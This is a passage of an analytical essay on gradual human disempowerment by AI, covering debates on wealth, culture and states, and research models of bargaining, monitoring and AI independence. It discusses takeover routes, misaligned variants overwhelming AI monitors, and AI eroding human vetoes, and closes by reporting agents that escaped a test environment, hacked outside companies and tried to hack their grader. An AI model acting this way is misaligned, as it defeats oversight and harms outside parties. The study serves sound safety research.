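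Davidson thought a scenario would count as a separate danger only if it worked without misalignment, left all humans without power, and was about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. He had not heard of one that met all three conditions. He accepted that a scenario in which everyone lost power even though researchers had solved alignment was coherent, but guessed that it was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

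David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, answered that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson thought this was fair and edited the post, changing "the convincing versions" to "the most convincing versions", which allows that other versions may be convincing too.

Davidson already had a rival explanation from a 2025 report he co-wrote on AI-enabled coups, in which a few people use AI to take power deliberately. His notes on the paper describe a slower route to a similar result. Elites let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, and everyone else loses influence without anyone having grabbed it. Davidson found this much easier to believe than a future in which the elites lose their influence too. The argument that followed was therefore mostly about whether elites would keep their influence. In the cement company, nobody disputed that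 the kiln workers could lose out, but people disagreed about whether the directors could too.

### Where the income goes

Davidson accepted that people would stop earning wages. But he expected the income to go to whoever owned the machines, and by default the owners would be humans, if only a small fraction of them. For AI systems to overtake these owners, they would have to build up wealth of their own, and he saw an obstacle in each case:

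- If AI systems earn no wages, all income is income from capital, and humans receive it.
- If they do earn wages, people can quickly build more computing power and run more of them. Competition then pushes wages down to the cost of running the systems, which leaves nothing to save.
- If they still earn a good deal more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give it to people.

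Duvenaud replied that the argument about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, since competition should make their revenue equal to their expenses. In practice some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but thought they would come close.

In an example with invented numbers, AI systems earn 100 and spend 98 on running costs, while human owners receive 50 from their capital and save a quarter of it. The AI systems save 2 and the humans save 12.5, so about 14 per cent of new savings belongs to AI. That share is far from a takeover but not negligible, and it would rise if the owners saved less.

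Duvenaud's point about tax was perhaps better. A business run by machines can blur the line between consumption and investment. The cement company's AI might buy ten times the computing power that the kiln needs and record it as a cost of production. Davidson called this an interesting and distinctive way for an economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, and noted that it could happen even if nobody paid those systems wages. But an AI chief executive that did this against the board's wishes would not be intent-aligned, so the example fits Davidson's thesis.

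Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter couldn't see how this restriction would help AI systems, which face at least the same restrictions. Davidson concluded that it would help the humans who are allowed to invest, which is again a case of power concentration.

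Kulveit worried more about whether property would stay secure, because owners depend on the state to enforce their rights. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. That seems right, and it means people who live on capital have more to fear from a single bad government.

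Davidson suggested that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then not depend on a new decision to redistribute income every year, but they would still need courts to protect their property.

### Where people's wants come from

Davidson expected AI to produce most of the culture that people consume. But he thought that as long as people had most of the money, the producers would have to please them. He also expected people to learn from one another's mistakes. They would see that people exploited by AI did badly, and they would copy those who chose better and gained status.

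Kulveit thought this relied too much on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given. Culture largely creates those preferences, so whoever produces most of it influences what buyers ask for. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power who run anonymous accounts that often influence right-wing debate on American Twitter. He thought they even affected the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson found the analogy interesting but pointed out that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture.

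Duvenaud didn't find human ownership reassuring, since the owners might be shareholders in companies that compete to produce the best clickbait. In an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described a similar problem in the market for short videos. Viewers often regret the time they spend watching, and the makers know what they are making, but makers who switch to longer, more educational videos lose views. Giving each of them a loyal AI would not change this.

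So a market can produce a result that almost nobody endorses without any AI disobeying anyone. But losing control is a much bigger step than wasting evenings. Culture would have to change so much that people chose to give up power, and Davidson doubted that it would. He reasoned that radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies, whereas people alive when advanced AI arrives may live for a very long time. Duvenaud replied that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, once they have stopped working and lost touch, and that he expects the same to happen to almost all humans.

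### Who gives the state its orders

Davidson's argument is strongest for the people who control the leading states and AI companies, whom he numbered at a few dozen. Like Shulman in 2021, he thought that if researchers had solved alignment, honest AI advisers would warn these people where their competition was heading. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they would badly want to keep their power. Even in the worst case, he thought, they could wait in a bunker while the competition continued and later take control of whatever their AI delegates had won.

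Kulveit replied, much as he had to Greenblatt, that leaders often serve their institutions and that the state's AI would serve the state. He said that in the United States, if the government's AI served the government in general, humans would end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would turn from a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

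Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the rubber-stamping and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit's two possibilities also leave out an arrangement republics already use for human officials. A finance ministry's AI could obey the minister within the limits of the office, then obey the next minister after an election. Those limits might fail under pressure, but they would keep the AI from belonging to one person or to nobody.

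Krueger thought leaders might give up control knowingly. He imagined a leader accepting a deal to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which an AI would take over everything the leader controlled and do what it wanted. If enough leaders accepted such deals, the rest might have to do the same to survive in the short term. Davidson thought this story involved misalignment, because a leader could hand control to an aligned AI that would keep representing their interests. Krueger disagreed, saying that circumstances can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals.

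Davidson's argument seems stronger here. An AI that is trying to do what its principal wants doesn't need to be bribed with future power. The deal makes sense only if the AI that wins today can't be trusted later. In what he called his "true objection", Krueger expects the alignment tax to be so large that competitors won't accept it. On that view, too, misalignment causes the disaster, as Davidson claimed, but discovering how to align AI doesn't prevent it.

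### What happened to the kings

The British monarchy became a test case for whether people can keep a title but lose the power that went with it. Kulveit pointed out that the country's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king originally had a lot of say over what they collected and could spend the money. In practice he can no longer do either, though officials still act in his name. Human owners might similarly receive income on paper from an AI economy they couldn't direct. Duvenaud used the same example in the 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, asking how someone who owned everything could have ended up as a figurehead.

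One commenter replied that the British monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it and lost his throne to a successor who agreed to give up most royal powers. A later king imposed unpopular taxes on the American colonies and lost them in a war, and then Louis XVI was executed in France. By the time Parliament asked for the remaining powers, British kings had every reason to agree. The commenter argued that the AI equivalent would be machines violently taking over some countries while others surrender without a fight, which looks like an ordinary AI takeover.

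The commenter did see one quieter cause. Most of the best writers were commoners, and their work sincerely convinced some aristocrats that they should give up power. AI that wrote most of what people read might convince them to do the same. But the court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's opinions because nobody on its own side was as witty, and wit would not be scarce in a world with advanced AI. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI writers, those writers might be about as engaging as the other 99 per cent.

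Someone else thought that medieval kings had never had the power they claimed. In this account, kings ruled only as long as the great lords let them, and the lords needed a royal court to settle their disputes. Once kings gained real power over the lords, the old reason for having a king disappeared. If that is right, people might keep their formal position in an AI economy for as long as it was useful to whoever held the real power. This is close to the 2025 paper's idea of implicit alignment.

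Force seems to have decided the most important contests, so the monarchy is poor evidence that power can be lost gradually without force. It is also a poor test of whether loyal AI would be enough to prevent disempowerment, because Parliament was never trying to do what the king wanted. A closer precedent would be a king who became a figurehead even though all his ministers served him faithfully.

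### Spirals and brakes

Krueger complained that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation, although one of Kulveit and colleagues' main arguments is that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. He worried less that people would fail to get a basic income than that they would come to believe in handing AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. Davidson replied that if the three systems started out good, it was unclear why they wouldn't help keep one another good. He accepted that ordinary competition could spread the belief Krueger feared even while people were rich, but he thought this was better described as competitive pressure to hand over power to misaligned AI.

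The philosopher Petr Jedlička made a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examined the 2025 paper alongside a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both, he argued, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. People act on what they expect. For example, a bank can fail just because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval of its own, perhaps before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

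This is a good argument against a smooth decline, but conflict doesn't always slow the decline. Duvenaud described to Wiblin how resistance could lead to a loss of freedom. If people's only income is a basic income from the state, their only way to get ahead is to campaign for a larger one. A country can tolerate some road-blocking while most people have jobs, but it may not when 30 or 40 per cent of them are free all day. Governments would restrict protest, and they would no longer need to let people move freely for work. Duvenaud admitted that the campaigning need not set groups against one another, since they could all ask for a larger total.

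An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the 2025 paper's first claim, that institutions broadly give people what they want. It cited a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. It also cited a survey in which the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. If institutions aren't good to begin with, Davidson's question about why they wouldn't stay good loses some of its force. But the policy study describes a minority of humans getting its way, which supports his view about power concentration at least as well as it supports the essay's argument.

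In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo treats the loss of human ability as a middle step in disempowerment. He argues that public outrage about selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. People then get out of practice and can no longer challenge what the AI does, even though they keep their votes throughout. The sequence is plausible, but a government could interrupt it by keeping enough people in practice, so Sahoo's argument needs competition or neglect to explain why no government would.

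### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit thought the debate would benefit from a better definition of "solving alignment". He proposed a common meaning, in which an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". Under this definition, he argued, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve neither misalignment nor power concentration among humans. They do involve misalignment if alignment means carrying out what all of humanity would want after ideal reflection.

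Davidson found this clarification useful because he disagreed even on the weaker meaning. If AI met that standard about as well as a fairly competent human would, he was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another commenter asked why he would still worry about power-seeking, since AI that well aligned would presumably not seek power either. Davidson explained that he was comparing his overall worries, and that gradual disempowerment seemed the smaller danger because he mostly didn't expect it if alignment had gone that well.

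The participants had identified where they disagreed. Kulveit's standard, like the 2025 paper's, is about the developer, while Christiano's definition is about the operator, so a system could be aligned by Kulveit's standard and misaligned by Christiano's.

Davidson's thesis allows for AI that is misaligned but doesn't seek power, a case he found distinct and interesting. Such AI might, for example, do well on tasks that people can check and neglect the rest. He wondered whether this state could last, because millions of AI researchers, working more than a hundred times as fast as humans, would spend years trying to improve alignment. If they were aligned enough to make real progress, their successors would make more. If not, the problem would probably become one of power-seeking AI.

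He also tried to make the best case for the other side, with a scenario in which researchers have solved alignment and people lose control anyway. AI companies could make truthful systems, but customers prefer flattery, and truthful systems make the companies look bad. States want AI that justifies what they are already doing. Eventually even the companies' owners believe their own product, and nobody hears a warning. A few people who insist on the truth keep their wealth, but they hold less than 1 per cent of the world's total and are outvoted on what to do with the stars.

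Davidson found this more convincing than he expected. He still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might well carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest system for themselves. The story is a candidate for a third kind of risk only if one accepts that a flattering AI is aligned with someone who asked for flattery, much as Byrnes had argued.

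*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, July 2025) divided the possible routes into finer categories. It considered how humanity could lose any meaningful influence over civilisation even if people could still switch their AI off. Several people who wrote the earlier 2025 paper mentored the project, so it is not an independent check on their work.

| What drives the loss | Routes |
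|---|---|
| The principals | Power collects in the hands of particular principals, or principals voluntarily hand it to AI |
| The AI's alignment | Misaligned AI takes over, the law locks in AI's position, or culture driven by AI changes people's values |
| The system as a whole | Shutdown costs too much, a human veto makes its user uncompetitive, or people never become good enough at coordinating |

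Davidson's two categories cover takeover and the concentration of power in a few principals. The routes in the last row are the hardest to fit into either category. For example, the cement board can dismiss its chief executive only by destroying the company. Davidson would presumably ask why the chief executive, if loyal, hadn't helped the board avoid this situation.

Power concentration is also usually underexplained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail, including when the AI works as its operators intend.

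### Whether to hand over, and whether to wait

Davidson thought the 2025 paper was too quick to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. He described humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He argued that if an aligned AI would do better, people could increase their effective control by letting it decide, and refusing might be a grave mistake. He compared human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. To explain how people lose their influence, Duvenaud made almost the same comparison in his interview, saying that putting a human surgeon in charge would look like letting a child operate on "Take Your Kid to Work Day".

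The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, offers distinctions that help here, although he wrote about AI seizing power and set the slower route aside. Having power *over* people doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach tells the players what to do, but with their consent and for their benefit. Power *to* do things isn't a fixed quantity either, since a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth while others gain health. Bales then separates three ways in which people could lose power:

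- **Domination:** AI has illegitimate power over them.
- **Incapacitation:** they can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

He imagines people running a flourishing society on Earth while AI decides what happens in the rest of the galaxy. These people are largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Davidson's handover could turn out like this or like the case of the coach and the team, depending on whether people could take their decisions back.

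*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they could. Whatever goal an AI has, the possibility that humans will overrule it makes that goal harder to achieve. So even a single AI with no competitors and a correct description of human welfare as its goal would have an incentive to weaken people's ability to overrule it. The paper compares the result to Alexis de Tocqueville's picture of a mild and caring power that keeps its subjects in permanent childhood. This is a serious objection to building AI that serves people's welfare, but a weaker one to intent-aligned AI, because an AI that weakened a veto its principal wanted to keep would not be doing what the principal wants.

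Some people who build AI seem resigned to a handover. In *Handing over humanity*, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be kind. He didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo spent three weeks in San Francisco and found such views common there. This evidence is anecdotal, but it makes a voluntary handover easier to imagine than Davidson's picture of leaders who cling to power would suggest.

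Davidson's last argument was that slow problems leave time to respond. He wanted people to work first on coups and AI takeover, because by the time either became obvious, it might be too late to stop. With gradual disempowerment, he argued, people could watch it begin, understand it better and use powerful AI to help. There is already some sign of public attention to the idea, which had reached mainstream news by October 2026 in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

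Duvenaud argued that people can see a problem coming and still be unable to stop it. Many people could see the First World War coming, and everyone knows that companies grow more bureaucratic with age. He also expects the early stages to be pleasant, with very cheap goods and services and people enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes after that economy has doubled many times and land or energy runs short. By then it may seem criminally decadent to let a few dozen humans occupy an acre that could support millions of artificial minds. If he is right, people would get the clearest warning long after they had lost the leverage to act on it.

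Duvenaud puts the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but he told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. He also doesn't expect the gradual process to run its full course. He thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment, as armies automate and citizens lose touch with the state, and then ends quickly in a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI. Davidson could accept most of that forecast. They would still disagree about when to act, because Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment would remove the protections people need against a coup or takeover.

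## 2025 and 2026: research on keeping institutions answerable to people

While Davidson and Duvenaud disagreed about how urgent the problem was, other researchers were looking for ways to keep companies and states answerable to people who have lost most of their leverage. This new work has so far produced many more proposals and mathematical models than tested institutions.

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025) that May. He guessed that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours.

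Some of the projects would test the assumption, shared by the paper's critics Greenblatt and Davidson, that owners will keep their property. Douglas expects that by default they won't, and complained that existing models treat property rights almost as an axiom. He wanted researchers to find out when such rights have broken down, and to study cases such as the Meiji Restoration in Japan, company rule in India and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. These studies could supply the statistics on aristocrats that a commenter had asked Millidge for. If owners usually kept their wealth and influence through such upheavals, that would count against the paper.

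Douglas also wanted to know how much of the problem comes from competition. He thinks many of the dangers would shrink greatly if loyal AI delegates could make every mutually beneficial deal at almost no cost (economists call such dealmaking Coasian bargaining). But he thinks some would remain, because a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do.

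Greenblatt questioned another item on the list, building AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Douglas argued that the period when a person with AI does better than AI alone is especially valuable and so worth prolonging. Greenblatt replied that more useful AI also attracts more investment in AI generally, so the delay would be slight at best. Both are guesses, and measuring how long people keep adding value in fields that adopt such tools would help decide between them.

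### Three workshops

The paper's authors also helped organise workshops on what a stable society might look like once machines can do all human work. The first was held in July 2025. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, its organisers asked what roles people could play in such a world and which good outcomes, if any, would be stable.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, spoke on whether goodness can compete with "Locusts" that use everything they have to replicate, the same contest that Shulman described in 2012. According to Schaeffer's (2025) notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Carlsmith distinguished the disadvantage of developing and using aligned AI from the disadvantage of having values at all. A cement company that refuses to break its promises will lose some deals however well its AI works. Better alignment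 research can't remove this second disadvantage, which may therefore be the recurring handicap that Greenblatt had doubted.

Two other speakers disagreed about whether competition forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that it sometimes does. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which two states can settle into an equilibrium that maintains welfare. This is mildly encouraging if two superpowers dominate, as Shulman had imagined, but it is little evidence of what would happen among twenty states.

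Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path by which human interests would survive. The best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also worried that holding a workshop would make it look as if experts had the problem under control.

A second workshop followed in San Diego in December. The draft programme included a talk by Millidge on when competition leads to values that people would recognise. Announcing the third, held in Berkeley in May 2026, the organisers asked whether any political equilibrium preserves human values that don't help anyone compete, and what happens when people are no longer the only source of ideas. The listed speakers included Christiano, Critch and Krueger. So far, the workshops have mainly helped researchers ask better questions.

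### Aligning AI and institutions together

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most ambitious programme. It argues that aligning each AI system with its operator can't guarantee good results for society, because the operator may be an institution whose goals conflict with everyone else's. It therefore proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value. Duvenaud is a co-author.

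They argue that information about what people want gets lost as it moves up through institutions. For example, someone wants meaningful contact with friends. The app records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Everyone involved may do their job well, and the person still ends up scrolling alone. Christiano had described a similar failure in 2019, in which machines pursue whatever people can measure.

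Edelman and colleagues blame the two usual ways of recording what people want. A list of preferences shows that someone chose A over B but not why, so an addiction looks the same as a considered choice. A written principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, helping could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. They propose a "thick model of value", a structured record that sets conditions on what counts as a value and represents the reasons for it and how it relates to other values.

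Their main example is an existing method called moral graph elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and others. It works like this:

1. A chatbot asks participants how ChatGPT should answer a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. Some begin with a slogan or a verdict. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. One participant who wanted to cite the Bible might settle on whether the girl has a chance to talk to mentors with more experience of life.
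3. Participants then compare these values in pairs, and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other in this situation would have become wiser.
4. The judgements form a graph, and an algorithm finds the values that the group as a whole considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is a high figure for a question about abortion, but the study concerned a chatbot's replies, and no participant's job or home was at stake.

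An obvious objection is that someone must still choose the values. Edelman and colleagues answer that a thick model is like a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. The comparison is imperfect, because one of the approaches they describe would exclude acquiring wealth on the grounds that it is only a means to other things, and many people would dispute that. Somebody also has to decide who takes part, which questions they answer, and what to do with the winning values. These choices are easier to inspect than the ones hidden in an engagement score, but a government or company that made them could still steer the result.

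The programme assumes that institutions would serve people if they understood them better. It does much less about institutions that already understand people but no longer need them. The economic proposal tries to address this problem with "market intermediaries", AI agents that bargain on behalf of thousands of customers. For example, a gym would be paid for keeping its members fit and lively instead of for selling memberships. This would give the gym a reason to serve people's interests, but only those of people who can pay.

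Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical. It would count against the programme if the winning values depended heavily on how the interview was worded, or if customers of such intermediaries were no better off than people with ordinary subscriptions.

### A representative for everyone

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, turned his earlier argument about AI representatives into a policy. He spent only about an hour and a half on the post. Combined, his two main proposals would work roughly as follows for a retired kiln worker:

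1. The law makes AI companies let outsiders retrain their models. Inspectors check that the access is genuine, or the companies hand copies of their models to secure third parties.
2. Other firms use this access to build versions that serve the user, and compete over how loyal those versions are.
3. The worker picks one. Besides investing her savings, it warns her if shareholders are losing control of a company or voters are losing control of the government.
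4. She acts on the warnings while she still has savings and a vote that counts.

The AI companies could still make money, much as a telephone company does when the law requires it to open its network to rivals. A separate safeguard would have to stop people from using the retrained models to make biological weapons.

Competition could undo this at the third step. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that companies and states will also have representatives and can pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but she might still outwit them because they are human. That chance mostly disappears if the company can buy far more AI reasoning than she can. A company can also design its AI systems to work together, whereas personal representatives serve people who want different things. Kulveit still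 thought representatives would help somewhat, but concluded that people also need a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a problem with the fourth step. If robots do everything the worker could do, she has nothing to bargain with, even if her representative gives her excellent advice. The commenter also expected governments to make the seemingly reasonable demand that every representative obey the law above its user, and then to rewrite the law. Someone else replied that the powerful are not one group, and that some of them would defend the system for their own reasons.

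Under Kulveit's post, another commenter proposed a sort of parliament in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI and the AIs debate under fixed rules. That would address the inequality between citizens, but the government would control the system meant to hold it accountable.

Researchers could test whether weaker representatives lose by having AI systems of unequal ability bargain repeatedly and checking whether the weaker side's share keeps falling. Kulveit's objection would be much weaker if it didn't, but if it did, Greenblatt's plan would have to equalise computing power as well as loyalty. Kulveit's group, ACS, began experiments of this kind but had to cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money.

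Representatives could also weaken the people they serve. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk. The AI gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how fast that happens. A test before launch might correctly show that no single answer can do much harm but still miss the danger, because the user's trust grows after launch. The cement directors were in a similar position when they moved from monthly reports to yearly ones.

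### Votes and red tape

Results are more encouraging for AI delegates with a more limited role. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulations of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. AI delegates learned how participants vote and stood in for those who were absent. Influence became more equal, and minorities got what they wanted more often. The results matched those of a full turnout, and the delegates rarely produced a winner that would have lost without them. Delegates may therefore be able to make up for low turnout. However, the simulations assume that the vote decides where the money goes, which the 2025 paper questions.

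Governments could also reserve some decisions for people, as the 2025 paper had suggested. Douglas called such red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He wanted researchers to develop indicators of lost influence first, so that governments would know which barriers were worth having.

Speed is the most likely reason for such limits to fail. Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI gets the permits for a huge construction project before the people it will displace can respond. A country can prevent this by requiring human officials at every stage, but it may fall behind one that doesn't. They suggest having AI negotiators represent the residents at the company's speed, using a structured record of the residents' values. The residents could inspect the negotiators' reasons afterwards, but construction might already have started.

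### What happens to the bystander

Few researchers have directly tested how loyal AI affects people it doesn't serve. The clearest experiment is in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which uses small grid worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant can move the boxes, which block anyone's path.

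Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", which measures how strongly the user's actions affect later states of the world. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random, the trained assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. It did this by moving boxes out of the user's way and into the bystander's, although it had no goal of harming anyone.

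The harm depended heavily on what the assistant was trying to maximise, even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always cause more harm. A technical remedy may therefore be possible. The experiment also favours the pessimists in one respect, because the bystander has no assistant and never learns to respond. It therefore supports only the narrow claim that an assistant's loyalty to one person can reduce another person's influence. Testing Greenblatt's view would require repeating the experiment with an equally good assistant for the bystander.

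### When people have nothing left to withhold

Other researchers have modelled the premise behind the 2025 paper's idea of implicit alignment, that powerful systems treat people well because they need them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The outcome depends on these quantities:

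| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed trend as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| κ | What the AI can produce for its own goal per unit of resources | Rises |
| θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people's help | Rises towards 1 |
| γ | What people could cost the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output | Falls |
| δ | The fraction of their earlier welfare that people would lose if bargaining failed | Rises |
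| *p* | The AI's bargaining power | Rises |
| α | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 | Left open |

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people hold all the resources and *s* is 1. If AI raises *s* to 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

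If the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0), it will leave them that tenth only if their leverage is worth more than a tenth of its output. Leverage is (1 − θ) + γ, where 1 − θ is what the AI would lose without their help and γ is the damage they could do to it in a conflict. Even then they may not get the tenth, because an AI with enough bargaining power will give them only what it must to keep them working. Competition between AIs for human partners raises what people get, but never above 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AI becomes independent of them.

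Once the AI needs nobody and people can't hurt it, only α protects them. Mohseni shows that α must then be at least

κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + 0.632),

where *x*ₕ is the share people need and 0.632 is their welfare before AI. With *x*ₕ at a tenth, this comes to about 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the direction does not. If human productivity grows as fast as κ, however, *x*ₕ shrinks to match and the requirement stays at 0.61. So the alarming version of the result needs an AI whose appetite for resources grows faster than people's needs fall.

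The model also covers competition among AI variants. If aligned variants leave people a tenth of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned ones grow faster, and they spread unless monitors take more than a tenth of their resources on average. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate 40 per cent of their resources take 20 per cent on average, which is enough. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, fewer of them do their job as misaligned variants spread, and with these numbers the misaligned variants take over once they pass half of the population. Choosing monitors from outside that population removes the tipping point.

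This strongly supports the claim that being needed is no substitute for alignment. It gives weaker support to the claim that alignment isn't enough, because α measures care for humanity as a whole, while Christiano's definition is about one operator. If the AI is obedient and so only a tool, Mohseni makes the people who control it the second party, and α becomes how much they care about everyone else. That is very close to Davidson's conclusion that the danger is power concentration. In the model, people also have leverage only if nobody can undercut them. If any of a thousand kiln crews would do, each crew gets no more than it would if bargaining failed, however badly the company needs a crew.

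Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, the trends in the table. If people kept finding new tasks that AI depends on, θ would stop rising and the argument would no longer hold.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when natural selection would favour AI that helps people. They answer that helping can work as insurance, because AI systems that share the same software and data centres may all fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have been useful to them.

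In an invented example, selfish systems multiply by 4 in a normal generation, while helpful ones only hold steady. In a generation with a shared failure, a fifth of the selfish systems survive, while people restore all of the helpful ones. Over one generation of each kind, an all-selfish lineage shrinks to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its size, and an all-helpful lineage stays at 1. A lineage whose members each have an even chance of being helpful grows at the average of the two rates in each generation, reaching 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness. But if the systems learn to restore themselves, the all-selfish lineage grows to 4 × 1 = 4, and selection no longer favours helpfulness.

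Lo and Zhao find that helpfulness also disappears if people are too bad at telling which systems helped them. Telling them apart takes effort, but everybody shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Even where selection preserves some helpfulness, there may not be enough for people to survive. Their model and Mohseni's both show what would follow if AI became independent, but neither measures how independent AI is.

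### Whether the work can wait

Greenblatt would leave much of this to later. He thought understanding how to align a whole civilisation was hard, and that aligned AI advisers could study it as needed, with people pooling money to pay for the research. Douglas partly agreed. He wanted a theory of how a society and its members shape each other that could explain, for instance, why the United States Constitution hasn't led to a centralisation of power. His best guess was that people would have to wait for early aligned AI to work it out, though he saw no harm in trying before then.

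Laine replied to Greenblatt that AI might become very good at improving measurable scores without being able to do real work on questions like these. He also thought governments would be slow to adopt ways of coordinating that nobody had tried at scale, so somebody had to start trying them.

Institutions may also be fixed in place before the advisers are ready, because the people who write their constitutions may not wait for the research. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to build extremely stable institutions with almost any values. Founders have always had to rely on successors, who could misread or ignore them. With AI, an institution could preserve whole minds and keep asking them what they would have wanted. Whether this stability was welcome or disastrous would depend on how good the constitution was.

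Mohseni's model makes the point more precise. People who can still halt the move to independent AI can demand a binding promise about how it will treat them afterwards. If they wait, they have to negotiate the same promise with a stronger party, and an AI that can outthink whoever enforces the promise may not keep it. Greenblatt may well be right that the theory can wait for better researchers than humans, but people lose their bargaining position by waiting, and advice on how to use it is worth much less after that.

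## Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on delegation, work and coordination

Some of what both sides expected has started to happen, but none of it directly tests the disputed case, which assumes AI that reliably tries to do what its operator wants. Present systems don't meet that standard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that the agents had also tried to hack the "grader" that scored them, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs.

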